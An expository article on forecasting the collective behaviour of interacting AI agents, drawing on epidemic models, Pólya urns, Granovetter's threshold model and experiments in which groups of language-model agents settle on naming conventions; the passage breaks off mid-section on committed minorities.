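# Forecasting outcomes when many interacting AI agents are deployed together

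## What a forecast of interacting AI agents has to predict

Forecasting interacting AI agents means estimating what a population of AI systems will do when each reacts to the others. The goal is to predict a collective result, such as the share of agents that adopt a habit, a committee's verdict, or the price at the end of a day of automated trading. Most of the theory comes from sociologists, epidemiologists and economists, who have studied the same problem in people for decades.

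An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to continue text, chooses the actions. It often has memory that lasts beyond a single exchange, and tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Developers mostly test such agents one at a time. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) criticise this practice in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* because the agents will soon interact with one another. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) trace the difficulty to the channel between agents, where one agent's output becomes the next agent's input. A test with fixed prompts cannot include inputs that arise only when other agents are running. An agent that would never start a false rumour may still pass one on, and enough such agents can spread it through a population. This is a cascade, a chain of choices in which each agent's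 choice makes others more likely to choose the same.

Some of the factors that affect the outcome are features of the deployment rather than of any single agent. Pierucci and colleagues list who can see whose output and after what delay, whether agents act in turn or all at once, and how much of their earlier exchanges they retain. Two deployments of the same model could differ in all of these and produce different outcomes. Where agents ignore one another, however, the group's result is the sum of the individual results, and a forecaster needs only tests of single agents.

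### Following individuals or following totals

An agent-based simulation represents each agent separately, and the modeller runs it to see what overall result the agents' interactions produce, rather than specifying that result in advance. In *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, a survey of the method, Axtell and Farmer describe its components: a population of agents, each with its own state (such as an income or an opinion); rules for how an agent in a given state acts; an environment, which may include a network of contacts; and a scheme that fixes the order in which agents update.

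A run is one simulation from start to end. The computer generates all the random events in a run from a number called the random seed. As Axtell and Farmer note, the same starting state and seed always give the same behaviour, so a single run shows only that a result can happen. To learn how often it happens, the modeller makes many runs with different seeds. This becomes expensive with LLM agents, since every choice by every agent in every run requires a call to a language model.

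An aggregate model tracks totals or averages rather than individuals. One way to build one is to write it down directly, as in system dynamics, a method developed at MIT in the 1950s and 1960s. A system-dynamics model consists of stocks (such as the number of agents with a habit), flows (such as new adopters per day) and feedback loops (such as adoption speeding up as adopters increase), usually written as differential equations. The modeller takes the rates from data on totals, or from judgement where data are missing.

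The alternative is to derive the equation from individual rules. Suppose that in each unit of time every agent reads one message from a randomly chosen other agent. If the sender has a certain habit and the reader doesn't, the reader copies it with probability p. Let x be the share of agents with the habit. The remaining share, 1 − x, can still acquire it, and each of these agents reads a message from an agent that has it with probability x, so x grows at the rate p·x·(1 − x). This is a mean-field equation, an aggregate equation derived from individual rules by assuming that each agent meets the population average. If p = 0.1 and 1% of agents have the habit at the start, half have it after about 46 units of time.

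The derivation is sound for a well-mixed population, in which any agent is equally likely to meet any other, but most networks are not well mixed. An agent's degree is its number of contacts, and a few agents of very high degree, called hubs, may do most of the spreading. A simulation can take the actual network as an input, which the equation above omits, though a modeller can recover part of the network's effect by writing separate equations for agents of high and low degree.

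A simulation therefore needs far more information than an aggregate model: rules and a starting state for every agent, and a specification of which agents interact. It produces a full history for each run and, over many runs, a spread of results. An aggregate model needs only a few starting totals and rates, and usually produces a single curve. It is faster and more transparent. An analyst can use algebra to find the value of a rate at which the behaviour changes, but with a simulation has to search for that value by trial and error.

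### Jumps, outcome ranges and path dependence

A jump occurs when a small change in a condition produces a large change in the collective outcome. Jumps are differences between set-ups, so a price that collapses within a minute in one run counts as a jump only if a slightly different condition would have left the price roughly unchanged. One common form involves a critical mass, the smallest share of agents that must stick to an alternative for the whole population to switch to it. Just below that share, the majority does not switch.

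The outcome range is how much results vary across repeated runs that have the same conditions and differ only in chance events. A standard deviation can express it, as can an interval containing the middle 90% of runs. When chance events are independent, the range shrinks with the square root of their number, so a hundred times as many events cut it to a tenth. If the range stays wide however large the population or however long the run, something is keeping chance events from cancelling out. When agents react to one another, the first explanation to check is that later choices amplify earlier ones.

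An outcome is path dependent when chance early events, or the order of early events, have a lasting effect on it. Forecasters can test for this directly by stopping a run early, copying its state, and continuing from that state many times with new random events. If the continuations end close together, and continuations from a different early state end somewhere else, early events determined the result. A wide range of outcomes doesn't prove path dependence, because a single random event at the end of each run could produce that range even if nothing early mattered.

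Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, warns that events in a given period may depend on the past even when the long-run result does not. He offers the westward expansion of the United States as a possible example, where farmers, trappers and gold finds decided which region filled up first, but settlers might have reached California anyway. Page also distinguishes early path dependence, where early chance events change the odds of what comes later, from sensitivity to initial conditions, where a tiny difference at the start of a system without any chance leads to a very different end. In a textbook example of each property, a forecast from the average goes wrong.

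### Coin tosses and the Pólya urn

If you toss a fair coin 10,000 times, the expected share of heads is 50%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. About 95% of such sets of 10,000 tosses give a share between 49% and 51%, so a forecast of 50% will rarely be far off.

An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another ball of the same colour, and repeats the process. Each red draw makes later red draws more likely, as in a cascade. According to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007), the mathematician George Pólya introduced this urn as a model of the spread of disease, among other things.

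After two draws the urn holds four balls. The probability of drawing red twice is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the probability of drawing blue twice is the same. Red then blue has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, as does blue then red, so the probability of drawing one of each is also 1/3. The urn is therefore equally likely to contain one, two or three red balls. The possible counts are equally likely after any number of draws n. A particular sequence with k red draws has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, whatever its order, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the probability of k red draws is 1/(n + 1) for every k. After 10,000 draws, the urn is equally likely to hold any number of red balls from 1 to 10,001. The share of red lies between 49% and 51% in only about 2% of runs, and in the middle 90% of runs it ranges from 5% to 95%.

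If the share of red is x, the next ball is red with probability x, so the expected share after the draw is still x. The mean-field equation for the average share is therefore dx/dt = 0, which forecasts a share of one half forever. This is exactly right for the mean of many runs, but it doesn't give the range of outcomes, and nearly every individual run produces a different share.

Running the urn for longer does not remove the effect of chance. The textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) shows five sample runs of 1,000 draws in which the share of red balls settles at a level determined by chance. Early draws matter most because the urn still holds few balls. The first draw moves the share of red from one half to two thirds or one third, while the ten-thousandth moves it by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The first ten draws account for five sixths of the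 variance in the final share, and the first hundred account for 98%.

Page objects to using the urn as the standard example of path dependence because, as the formula above shows, its composition depends on the number of red and blue draws, not on their order. The urn still qualifies under the wider definition, which includes dependence on which early events happened by chance as well as on their order.

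Reinforcement alone does not guarantee such an effect. Pemantle describes a variant by Bernard Friedman in which every draw also adds some balls of the other colour. Even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of its own colour and only one of the other, the share of red eventually returns to one half. The strength of the reinforcement also matters. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) sets out what happens when the chance of drawing a colour depends on a power of the number of its balls. With an exponent below 1, the two colours end with equal shares, and with an exponent above 1, a single colour takes every draw from some point on. The average share of each colour across runs stays at one half in both cases, but a modeller who puts the exponent at 0.95 when it is 1.05 will forecast an even split and get a monopoly if the process runs long enough.

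### Granovetter's crowd

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined a crowd of 100 people. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before he or she joins in. One person has threshold 0, one has threshold 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody else would join in.

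No chance is involved, so each crowd gives the same number of rioters every time it is started again. The outcome range is therefore zero, but the jump is nearly as large as a crowd of 100 allows. The average threshold moves only from 49.50 to 49.51, so an equation that describes the crowd by its average threshold must give practically the same answer for both crowds. If every member had that average threshold, nobody would go first and there would be no riot.

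An aggregate equation can forecast these outcomes without a simulation. Granovetter's is r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t and F(x) is the share of people with a threshold of at most x. In the first crowd, the number of rioters goes 0, 1, 2, 3 and on to 100. In the second, it goes 0, 1, 1 and stays there. The equation gets both right, even though it tracks only totals, because its input is the whole distribution of thresholds rather than their average.

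A perfectly even row of thresholds with one person missing is contrived, so Granovetter also tried normally distributed thresholds with a mean of 25. As the standard deviation grows, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. Near that value, someone who knew the mean exactly and the standard deviation to within one point could not tell whether a crowd would end up with about six rioters or nearly 100.

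Even the full distribution of thresholds in a population is not enough to predict what a random sample of it will do. Suppose that thresholds in a city are spread evenly from 0 to 99, and that 100 people gather at random. There is a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that none of them has threshold 0, in which case nobody riots. In another 14% of gatherings, one person has threshold 0 but nobody has threshold 1, so the riot stops at one person. The equation, with the city's distribution as its input, gives 100 rioters every time. Friendships also affect the outcome. When Granovetter gave friends more influence than strangers, the full riot proved unstable under almost any pattern of friendships, and the most common result was a single rioter. The result for the crowd with the gap barely changed, and its riots rarely grew beyond five or ten people.

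All of this assumes that people keep to their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let each person join with a probability that rises smoothly around the threshold, which amounts to an average error rate of 3%. They drew thresholds for crowds of 100 from the normal distribution at its critical point. With exact thresholds, nearly everyone rioted in a quarter of the crowds, and the riot failed to spread in the rest. Small individual errors made the outcome more predictable. Participation converged to 100% within about 25 time steps, because someone eventually joined before their threshold was reached and filled the gap that would have stopped the riot from spreading.

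However, the errors helped little in groups of ten, and in groups with too few instigators they occasionally set off a cascade that would not have started without them, which made the outcome harder to predict. Still, LLM agents commonly generate text with some randomness, so an example that depends on one missing threshold probably exaggerates how fragile a large population of them would be.

### Forecasts as probability distributions

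In Macy and Evtushenko's experiment with exact thresholds, average participation was 25%, but hardly any of the crowds had participation near that level. An operator deciding whether to switch on a system also cares less about the average than about the chance of a bad result. A useful forecast therefore assigns a probability to every possible outcome. A forecast for the Pólya urn gives every composition the same probability. One for a random gathering in Granovetter's city gives a 37% chance of no rioters, 14% of exactly one, and 49% of more than one.

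When outcomes are path-dependent, the forecast should also change as the run goes on. If 75 of the first 100 draws from the urn were red, the distribution for the final share of red narrows to around 75%, with a standard deviation of about four points. Observing the early stage of a deployment can therefore improve the forecast more than building a better model would.

A single run seldom shows that a probability was wrong, so forecasters keep score over many runs. The usual measure for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

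Red has a 40% chance of ending with more than 60% of the urn. Suppose this happens in four runs out of ten. A forecaster who reasons from red's average share, one half, gives the event a probability of 0 each time and scores (4 × 1 + 6 × 0)/10 = 0.40. A forecaster who knows the distribution gives it a probability of 0.4 each time and scores (4 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.16)/10 = 0.24.

In general, a forecast f of an event with true probability p has an average Brier score of (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the forecaster's own error and is zero only when f = p, so forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. The second term comes from chance that no one can remove before the run begins. Here it is 0.24, so a forecaster who knows p scores only slightly better than one who always answers 50% and scores 0.25, and it would take a great many runs to tell them apart. For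 a quantity such as the final share itself, one can compute the Brier score at every possible cut-off and add up the results.

### Four questions and the order of the cases

Nine cases follow, and each of them faces the same questions:

- Did a jump occur?
- How far did repeated runs differ?
- Did early events fix the result?
- Would an aggregate model have foreseen it?

The cases run from most to least controlled, because control determines how well anyone can predict the outcome. The builders of an epidemic model wrote every rule and can repeat a run thousands of times. In experiments with language models or people, researchers set the conditions and can repeat the trial, but they have to infer how the participants make decisions. Simulated towns have more moving parts and are harder to repeat. A particular market crash or deployment of agents happens only once, so any estimate of the range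 of outcomes has to come from a model of what else might have happened. Models of whole societies come last because they mostly describe future outcomes, which leaves little to check them against.

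## One epidemic simulated in two ways

An epidemic spreads much as a habit or a rumour does. With an invented epidemic, a modeller can compare a simulation of individuals with equations for totals under the same assumptions. *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion* (Rahmandad and Sterman, 2007) makes this comparison for an imaginary disease about as contagious as smallpox.

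### The equations

Their aggregate model is the SEIR model, a standard tool in epidemiology. It divides N people into four groups: susceptible (S), exposed (E), infectious (I) and removed (R). Exposed people have caught the disease but have no symptoms yet, and in this version they are already contagious. Removed people have recovered or died and cannot catch it again. The sizes of the groups change as follows:

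- dS/dt = −f
- dE/dt = f − εE
- dI/dt = εE − δI
- dR/dt = δI

The number of new infections per day is f = (c₁i₁E + c₂i₂I) × S/N, where c is the number of contacts a contagious person has per day and i is the probability that a contact with a susceptible person transmits the disease. Subscript 1 refers to exposed people and subscript 2 to infectious people. S/N equals the chance that a given contact is susceptible only if the population is well mixed. On average, people stay exposed for 1/ε = 15 days and then infectious for 1/δ = 15 days.

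An exposed person has 4 contacts a day and infects 5% of them, causing 3 infections in 15 days. Once infectious, the person has symptoms and meets only 1.25 people a day but infects 6% of them, adding 1.125 infections. The total, 4.125, is the basic reproduction number (R0), the average number of people one case infects when everyone else is susceptible. In a population of 200 that starts with two exposed people, the equations predict that 98% will eventually catch the disease and that illness will peak on day 48, with 27% of people ill at once.

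If R0 is below 1, the outbreak shrinks from the start. If R0 is above 1, the share F that ends up infected satisfies R0 = −ln(1 − F)/F, which gives 18% at an R0 of 1.1, 58% at 1.5 and 80% at 2. In the equations, the final share rises steeply but continuously above the threshold, without a jump like the one in Granovetter's crowd.

### Ten thousand simulated outbreaks

The agent-based version uses the same rates for its 200 people. Chance determines who meets whom, which contacts transmit the disease and how long each person stays in each stage. Rahmandad and Sterman tried five networks:

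- Fully connected: anyone can meet anyone, as in the equations.
- Random: each person has links to a random selection of the others.
- Scale-free: most people have few links, but there are a few hubs.
- Small world: people have links to their neighbours on a ring, but 5% of the links go to someone random instead.
- Ring lattice: people have links only to the five nearest neighbours on each side.

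All the networks except the first had about ten links per person. Each network had one set of runs with identical people and another in which people varied in how often they used their links, and those with more links had more contacts. The average contact rate always matched the equations, and each of the ten conditions had 1,000 runs, so any difference in the average result had to come from the network, variety among people or chance.

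The table gives the average for identical people first and for varied people second. An asterisk means the equations' prediction lies outside the range covering 95% of runs.

| | Ever infected | Most ill at once | Day of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 98% | 27.1% | 48 |
| Fully connected | 97% / 90%* | 29.1% / 27.1% | 50 / 45 |
| Random | 92%* / 86%* | 26.5% / 25.1% | 53 / 50 |
| Scale-free | 92%* / 80%* | 24.6% / 23.9% | 61 / 44 |
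| Small world | 92% / 83%* | 18.1%* / 16.5%* | 87 / 84 |
| Ring lattice | 65% / 51%* | 9.3%* / 8.5%* | 84 / 75 |

The day of the peak was within the 95% range in all ten conditions, the height of the peak in six, and the final share in only three.

Clustering slows the disease because a contagious person's contacts are also in contact with one another. On the ring, people near an outbreak soon meet mostly others who already have the disease, even while the rest of the population is still susceptible, and the epidemic moves along as a wave. Variety in the number of contacts speeds up the start of the epidemic, because people with many contacts catch the disease early. But they also recover or die early, and those who remain have fewer contacts, so the epidemic ends sooner and infects fewer people.

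Rahmandad and Sterman argue that many of these differences matter little in practice. In the scale-free network with varied people, the average peak came on day 44 with 23.9% of people ill, fairly close to the equations' result. The four-day difference in timing is small compared with the uncertainty a health official would face. Even with a perfect simulation of that population, the official would have to prepare for a peak anywhere between day 4 and day 75, with between 4% and 31.5% of people ill.

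However, a prediction can pass this test just because the runs differ so much. On the ring with identical people, the equations predict that 98% will catch the disease, while the runs average 65%. An official who used the equations would overestimate total cases by half. The prediction still counts as inside the range because the standard deviation across runs is 29 percentage points.

How well the methods agree also depends on how contagious the disease is. In a supplement, Rahmandad and Sterman halved all contact rates, which lowered R0 to 2.06. The equations predicted that 81% of people would eventually be infected. With identical people, the runs averaged 68% in the fully connected network, 25% in the small world and 13% on the ring. When they doubled the original rates instead, every condition averaged at least 94% and the equations predicted almost 100%. A very contagious disease reaches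 nearly everyone whatever the network, so the equations are least reliable for diseases barely contagious enough to spread.

### Why the average outbreak may never happen

Part of the gap at low R0 appears even when everyone can meet everyone. Suppose an outbreak in a large, well-mixed population starts with one case, and each case infects two others on average. Suppose also that infectious periods are exponentially distributed, so a person's chance of recovering tomorrow is the same however long they have been ill. The equations predict that about 80% of people will catch the disease.

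Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, and an infected person is twice as likely to infect someone as to recover first. The first person therefore recovers before infecting anyone with probability 1/3 and infects someone with probability 2/3. Let q be the probability that the chain of infections started by one case dies out. If the first person infects someone, there are two cases, and both chains die out with probability q². Therefore q = 1/3 + (2/3)q². The solutions are 1/2 and 1, and the probability of dying out is the smaller one, 1/2.

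Half of the simulated outbreaks end after a few cases, and the other half infect about 80% of the population. The average share infected is about 40%, but hardly any outbreak ends near that. A hospital that prepared for the average would have far too many beds or far too few.

The runs with an R0 of 2.06 show the same split. Fewer of these outbreaks should die out, because they started with two cases rather than one and because a contagious period made of two stages varies less than a single exponential period. Adapting the calculation gives a 39% chance that the chain of infections from one case dies out and a 15% chance that both chains do. In the fully connected network with identical people, 16% of Rahmandad and Sterman's runs infected less than a tenth of the population. The average across all runs was 68%, so the other runs must have averaged about 80%, which means the equations described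 the outbreaks that took off very well. A forecaster could combine the two calculations to predict a 15% chance of a handful of cases and an 85% chance of about 81% infected, without simulating individuals.

Early events therefore largely determine the result, even in a larger population. At the original R0 of 4.125, the standard deviation of the final share in the fully connected network with identical people was 14 percentage points for 50 people and 17 for 800. Most of that spread comes from the 2% or 3% of outbreaks that die out, and both populations start with two cases. Watching the first weeks improves a forecast much more than a larger population does. In the one-case example, once ten people are contagious at the same time, the chance that all their chains die out is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

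### Equations that fit the past and miss the intervention

Nobody knows the exact rates in a real outbreak, so epidemiologists often estimate them by fitting a model to case counts. Rahmandad and Sterman imitated this by treating 2,000 of their simulated outbreaks, 200 from each condition, as real. For each one, they adjusted the two transmission probabilities and the average time people stay exposed until the equations matched the simulated curve as closely as possible. The median R², which is 1 for a perfect match, was at least 0.985 in every condition, including the ring.

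The rates that produced this fit were wrong. On the ring with identical people, the median estimate of R0 was 1.61, but the true value was 4.125. By the formula for the final share, if 65% of a well-mixed population catches a disease, R0 must be −ln(0.35)/0.65, or about 1.6. The equations cannot represent clustering, so the fitted rates describe a less contagious disease instead.

The fits also used each entire outbreak, over 300 or 500 days. A high R² therefore shows that the equations can describe a finished outbreak, which is easier than predicting the rest of an outbreak from its first few weeks.

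The supplement contains a harder test, in which people start to reduce their contacts after two confirmed cases and cut them to 15% of normal by the tenth. This could represent quarantine or fear. With the true rates, the equations predict that the final share of people infected falls from 98% to 19%. In the scale-free network with varied people, the simulated outbreaks reached 25% of the population on average, while the equations with fitted rates predicted 6%. Across all ten conditions, the fitted equations were about as likely to be better as worse on the final share, but nearly always worse on the timing and height of the peak. Rahmandad and Sterman conclude that a good match to past behaviour does not mean simple equations can assess a policy. The same problem could arise if an operator fitted a curve to the past spread of a habit among AI agents and used it to predict the effect of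 limiting their messages.

### Detail against breadth

When two models disagree, it can be hard to tell whether the choice of method is responsible, as a dispute over smallpox shows. As Rahmandad and Sterman recount, Kaplan, Craft and Wein used equations in 2002 to study a smallpox attack on a city of 10 million and recommended vaccinating essentially everyone. Halloran and colleagues simulated 2,000 individuals and favored tracing and vaccinating the contacts of each case. Halloran's group argued that the equations were wrong to assume a well-mixed population. Kaplan and Wein then put Halloran's population, vaccination rates and initial number of cases into their own equations and got nearly the same results as the simulation, so the two groups had disagreed mainly because they used different inputs.

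Following individuals can capture features that totals leave out. Osgood, in *Using Traditional and Agent Based Toolsets for System Dynamics*, names lasting links between particular people, memory and variety. The SEIR equations have no memory, so a person who has been ill for a month is as likely to recover tomorrow as one who fell ill today. Variety quickly makes an aggregate model large because every yes-or-no characteristic doubles the number of groups. Ten such characteristics turn one group into 1,024, while a simulation that follows individuals only stores ten more facts about each person.

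Pierucci and colleagues note that deployments of AI agents also differ in how the agents are linked and how much they remember. If the links are uneven and lasting, or the agents act on a long history, Osgood's argument is a reason to use a simulation.

A modeller usually has to guess many of the values for individuals in the simulation. Osgood points out that very different guesses often reproduce the known data equally well, so a good match does not show which guess is right. The simulation also takes more computing time, which leaves less time to try other assumptions. It tracks 800 quantities for 200 people, whereas the epidemic equations track four, and the work can grow with the square of the population. Osgood also warns that detail can make users too confident in a model that is "precise but not accurate".

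For Rahmandad and Sterman, the main drawback of a detailed model is that it leaves the modeller less time to include other things. When people in the model reacted to the disease by reducing their contacts, the final share infected fell by 79 percentage points in the equations. In the original runs, the largest gap between the equations and any network's average was 47 points. Mapping contacts in detail is therefore a poor use of time if it leaves none for modelling how people respond. The same is true if it leaves no time to establish basic facts about the disease. Estimates of R0 for smallpox range from 3 to 6, and raising it from 3 to 6 in the equations moves the peak from day 64 to day 36.

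Modellers who prefer simulations reasonably reply that people respond to a disease as individuals. Osgood finds it easiest to represent such choices at that level, and reports that building the simulation is sometimes quicker than working out the statistics that an aggregate model would need. Modellers who prefer equations can reply that theirs need not be as crude as the four-group version. They can add groups for age or location, or use a stochastic compartment model, which keeps a whole-number count for each group and moves people between groups at random. Such a model produces a range of outcomes, including outbreaks that die out, with much less computation than a full simulation. Rahmandad and Sterman used only four groups to make the contrast as large as possible, so their results probably understate what a good aggregate model can do.

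The choice can still change a decision. In the scale-free network, reducing contacts spared 75% of the population from infection when people were identical, but 59% when they varied. Suppose that reducing contacts through a quarantine costs C per resident and that each avoided case is worth b. If C/b is 0.65, the quarantine is worthwhile when people are identical but not when they vary, so a modeller who left out the variation would wrongly recommend it for a varied population.

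Other direct comparisons mostly agree with this one. *A recent overview of the integration of System Dynamics and Agent-based Modelling* (Nava Guerrero, Schwarz and Slinger, 2016) cites studies in health, economics, transport, land use and education in which the two methods gave similar results under many conditions. It recommends agent-based simulation where clustered networks of varied individuals are central to the problem.

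An epidemic is also a fairly easy test for equations, because the SEIR model follows only one course for any given set of rates. Rahmandad and Sterman mention a 2003 study by Edwards and colleagues on the spread of innovations, which found that a simulation and its aggregate version can diverge when the aggregate version has several stable end states. A group of language models that could settle on any of several conventions also has several stable end states.

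### Hybrid models

A modeller can also combine the two methods, simulating individuals where variety or chance matters and tracking totals elsewhere. Nava Guerrero and colleagues describe a design that divides a landscape into cells, each with its own system-dynamics model, and lets individual agents move between them. Each agent responds to the conditions in its current cell. Such a model can take less time to run than a full simulation and still represent differences between individuals.

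*Integrating System Dynamics and Agent-Based Models for Enhanced Analysis in Sustainable Development* (Callegari and Feder, 2024) suggests a way to build a hybrid. The modeller starts with a simple, widely known aggregate model and looks for the variables where differences between individuals matter most. For each of these, the modeller adds an agent-based model that other researchers have already validated, if one exists. The aggregate and agent-based models run in parallel, each taking the other's latest output as its input at every step. The modeller stops adding parts when the hybrid captures the important differences or becomes unmanageable.

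Few researchers have tried this, at least in the field that Callegari and Feder study. They cite a review of ten years of simulation models in sustainability research, in which 49% of the models were agent-based and 46% used system dynamics. The review found only two articles that combined the methods, both on water use. Callegari and Feder attribute this to the range of expertise required, the demand for data and computing power, and the difficulty of tracing an overall result back to its cause. They expect hybrids to give more reliable scenarios, but their paper proposes the approach without testing that claim.

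### The forecasting record

The case that agent-based models are more realistic is stronger than the case that they forecast better. Axtell and Farmer, who favour the method, describe it as mainly a complement to conventional economic models. Where the two methods compete, they expect evidence to eventually show which is better, and they call for a more serious effort to start collecting it. In their survey, they list forecasting among the challenges that agent-based models still face.

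Data on totals may not settle the matter. *Study of Network Migration to New Technologies using Agent-based Modeling Techniques* (Das, Drogon and colleagues, 2013) models how network operators adopt new technologies. According to the paper, earlier work with both methods had produced the same S-shaped curve, in which most operators switch within a short period. The paper still uses an agent-based model because operators respond mainly to their neighbours. That is a good reason to expect a simulation to give more information about which operators will switch next, but it does not show that the simulation would predict the total any better.

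Similarly, the comparisons in this section did not test forecasts against real outcomes. Rahmandad and Sterman treated the simulation as the truth and measured how far the equations departed from it, while Kaplan and Wein checked one model against another. A test of forecasting would have both methods assign probabilities to a real outcome before anyone knew it, then score those probabilities, for example with the Brier score.

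## How groups of language models settle on a convention and drop it

When a group only needs to agree and several answers would work equally well, it can settle on any of them. The usual example is which side of the road to drive on. Language models make such groups practical to study because a researcher can rerun the same group hundreds of times and test how the model responds to any history of interactions.

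### The naming game

The standard experiment is the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and try to say the same word. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had LLM agents play it as follows:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a word from a fixed list without seeing the other's choice.
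3. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent adds both words and the payoff to its memory, which holds its last five rounds.

The program then picks another pair, with any agent equally likely to meet any other. Every word earns the same reward. Agents see no figures on how popular a word is, unlike people who see a song chart or a post's share count. The researchers also don't mention the group in the prompt. They describe a game between Player 1 and Player 2 and ask which word Player 1 should pick.

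The groups settled on a single letter even though nothing in these rules rewards agreement across the group. The main experiment used groups of 24 agents, a list of ten letters and four models: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 from Meta, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. Most meetings failed at first, and several letters stayed about equally popular. Then one letter became more popular than the others, and soon every agent used it. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet.

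### A preference that no single agent shows

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested whether the letters were interchangeable to the agents by cutting the list to two, Q and M. If they were, each letter would win about equally often. With an empty memory, Llama 3 picked M in 48.7% of 5,000 trials and Llama 3.1 in 50.8% of 10,000, neither significantly different from 50%. Yet groups of each model settled on M in all 40 runs. Llama 2 groups chose M in 36 of 40 runs and Claude groups in 26 of 40, though the Claude result could be chance.

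The preference comes from how the models respond to mixed histories. After one round, Llama 3.1 nearly always repeated a letter that had matched and switched away from one that had not, and it treated Q and M almost alike. After two rounds, it favored M. An agent that had said M and heard Q, then said Q and heard M, chose M 85% of the time, while an agent with the mirror image of that history chose Q only 45% of the time. Across the likely histories, agents chose M 56% of the time on their third choice. As more agents say M, more rounds with M succeed, which leads still more agents to say it.

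A developer who tested the model only with an empty memory would have missed this. But the cause is how a single agent responds, so tests of single agents could reveal it if they included the histories that arise in a group.

### Large groups become predictable

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded the probability that a model would pick each of two words, given every possible memory of up to five rounds. One round has four possible records, since the agent and its partner each said one word or the other, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories. The list of probabilities for each memory is the model's policy. A simulated agent looks up its current memory in the list and draws a word with the listed probabilities, so a run needs no further calls to the language model.

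They did this for GPT-4o from OpenAI, Phi-4 from Microsoft, QwQ-32B from Alibaba's Qwen team and Llama 3.1, using eleven pairs of words prone to bias, such as "her" and "his". In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened single agents' initial preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where there had been none. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but groups of QwQ and Phi-4 settled on "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

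For very large groups, the policy can go straight into a mean-field equation:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

x_k is the share of agents whose memory is in state k. Each meeting updates an agent's memory, so agents leave state k at the rate x_k, which gives the first term. The double sum is the rate at which agents enter state k. An agent in state i meets a partner in state j with probability x_i·x_j, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that the agent is in state k afterwards.

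An invented example with two states shows how this works. Suppose each agent simply holds word A or word B, and nothing changes when two agents with the same word meet. When an A-holder meets a B-holder, the A-holder keeps A with probability 0.5 and the B-holder switches to A with probability 0.6. If half the agents hold each word, each of the four kinds of meeting has probability 0.25, and the equation for A gives

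dx_A/dt = −0.5 + 0.25 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0) = 0.025.

The share holding A therefore starts to grow. For any share x, the growth rate is 0.1·x·(1 − x), the same form as for the spreading habit in the first section. Under this equation, A always reaches 88% after 20 units of time and 99% after 46.

A small group can still end up with B. When holders of different words meet, both leave with A with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and both leave with B with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Otherwise the totals stay the same. The odds that a change in the totals favours A are therefore three to two. If half of N agents start with each word, A wins with probability 1/(1 + (2/3)^(N/2)). That is 60% for two agents, 88% for ten and 99.2% for 24. With 100 agents, B wins about once in 600 million runs.

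The weaker the preference, the larger the group must be before chance stops mattering. If B-holders switch with probability 0.52 instead of 0.6, A wins only 72% of runs with 24 agents and 98% with 100. If they switch with probability 0.5, the equation gives dx_A/dt = 0, as it did for the Pólya urn, and chance decides the winner in a group of any size.

The simulations with real policies followed the same pattern. In every case where a group could agree at all, one word won more often as the group grew, until it won every run. Two agents were enough for this when Llama chose between "short" and "tall", but when QwQ chose between "Black" and "White", chance still affected the result in groups of up to about 10,000. Early events decide the result in small groups because a word with a slight early lead soon fills most agents' memories, while in large groups early chance differences average out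 before they can spread. Group size can also change which word is favoured. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favour "gay".

When agents remember five rounds, the aggregate model has 1,365 linked equations. Like Granovetter's equation, it works because it tracks a distribution rather than an average. It predicts which convention will win in large groups, but for a small group it doesn't give the probability that a different one will win, so a forecaster still has to run the simulation repeatedly.

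The equations also show whether a convention is stable once a group has agreed on it, meaning that small disturbances die out. For GPT-4o and Phi-4, both words were stable in all eleven pairs. A large group that starts with empty memories reaches the same word every time, but one that already uses the other word will keep it. A forecast therefore needs to account for the group's history as well as its model. In two of the Llama pairs, "old"/"young" and "less"/"more", neither word was properly stable, and large groups never agreed, as the equations predicted.

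### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

To measure the critical mass for overturning a convention, researchers add committed agents, which always say the other word whatever they hear.

A simple rule shows why a jump can occur. Suppose every ordinary agent remembers the last three words it heard and says the one in the majority. All of them have been saying A when a share p of agents starts to say only B. If y is the share of all spoken words that are B, an ordinary agent has heard B at least twice with probability 3y² − 2y³. The group therefore settles where

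y = p + (1 − p)(3y² − 2y³).

When p is below 1/9, or about 11.1%, this equation has a solution with y below 1/4, and B stops spreading at that solution. Above 1/9 that solution no longer exists, and B takes over. With 11% of agents committed, only 13% of the ordinary agents end up saying B, but with 12% committed, all of them do.

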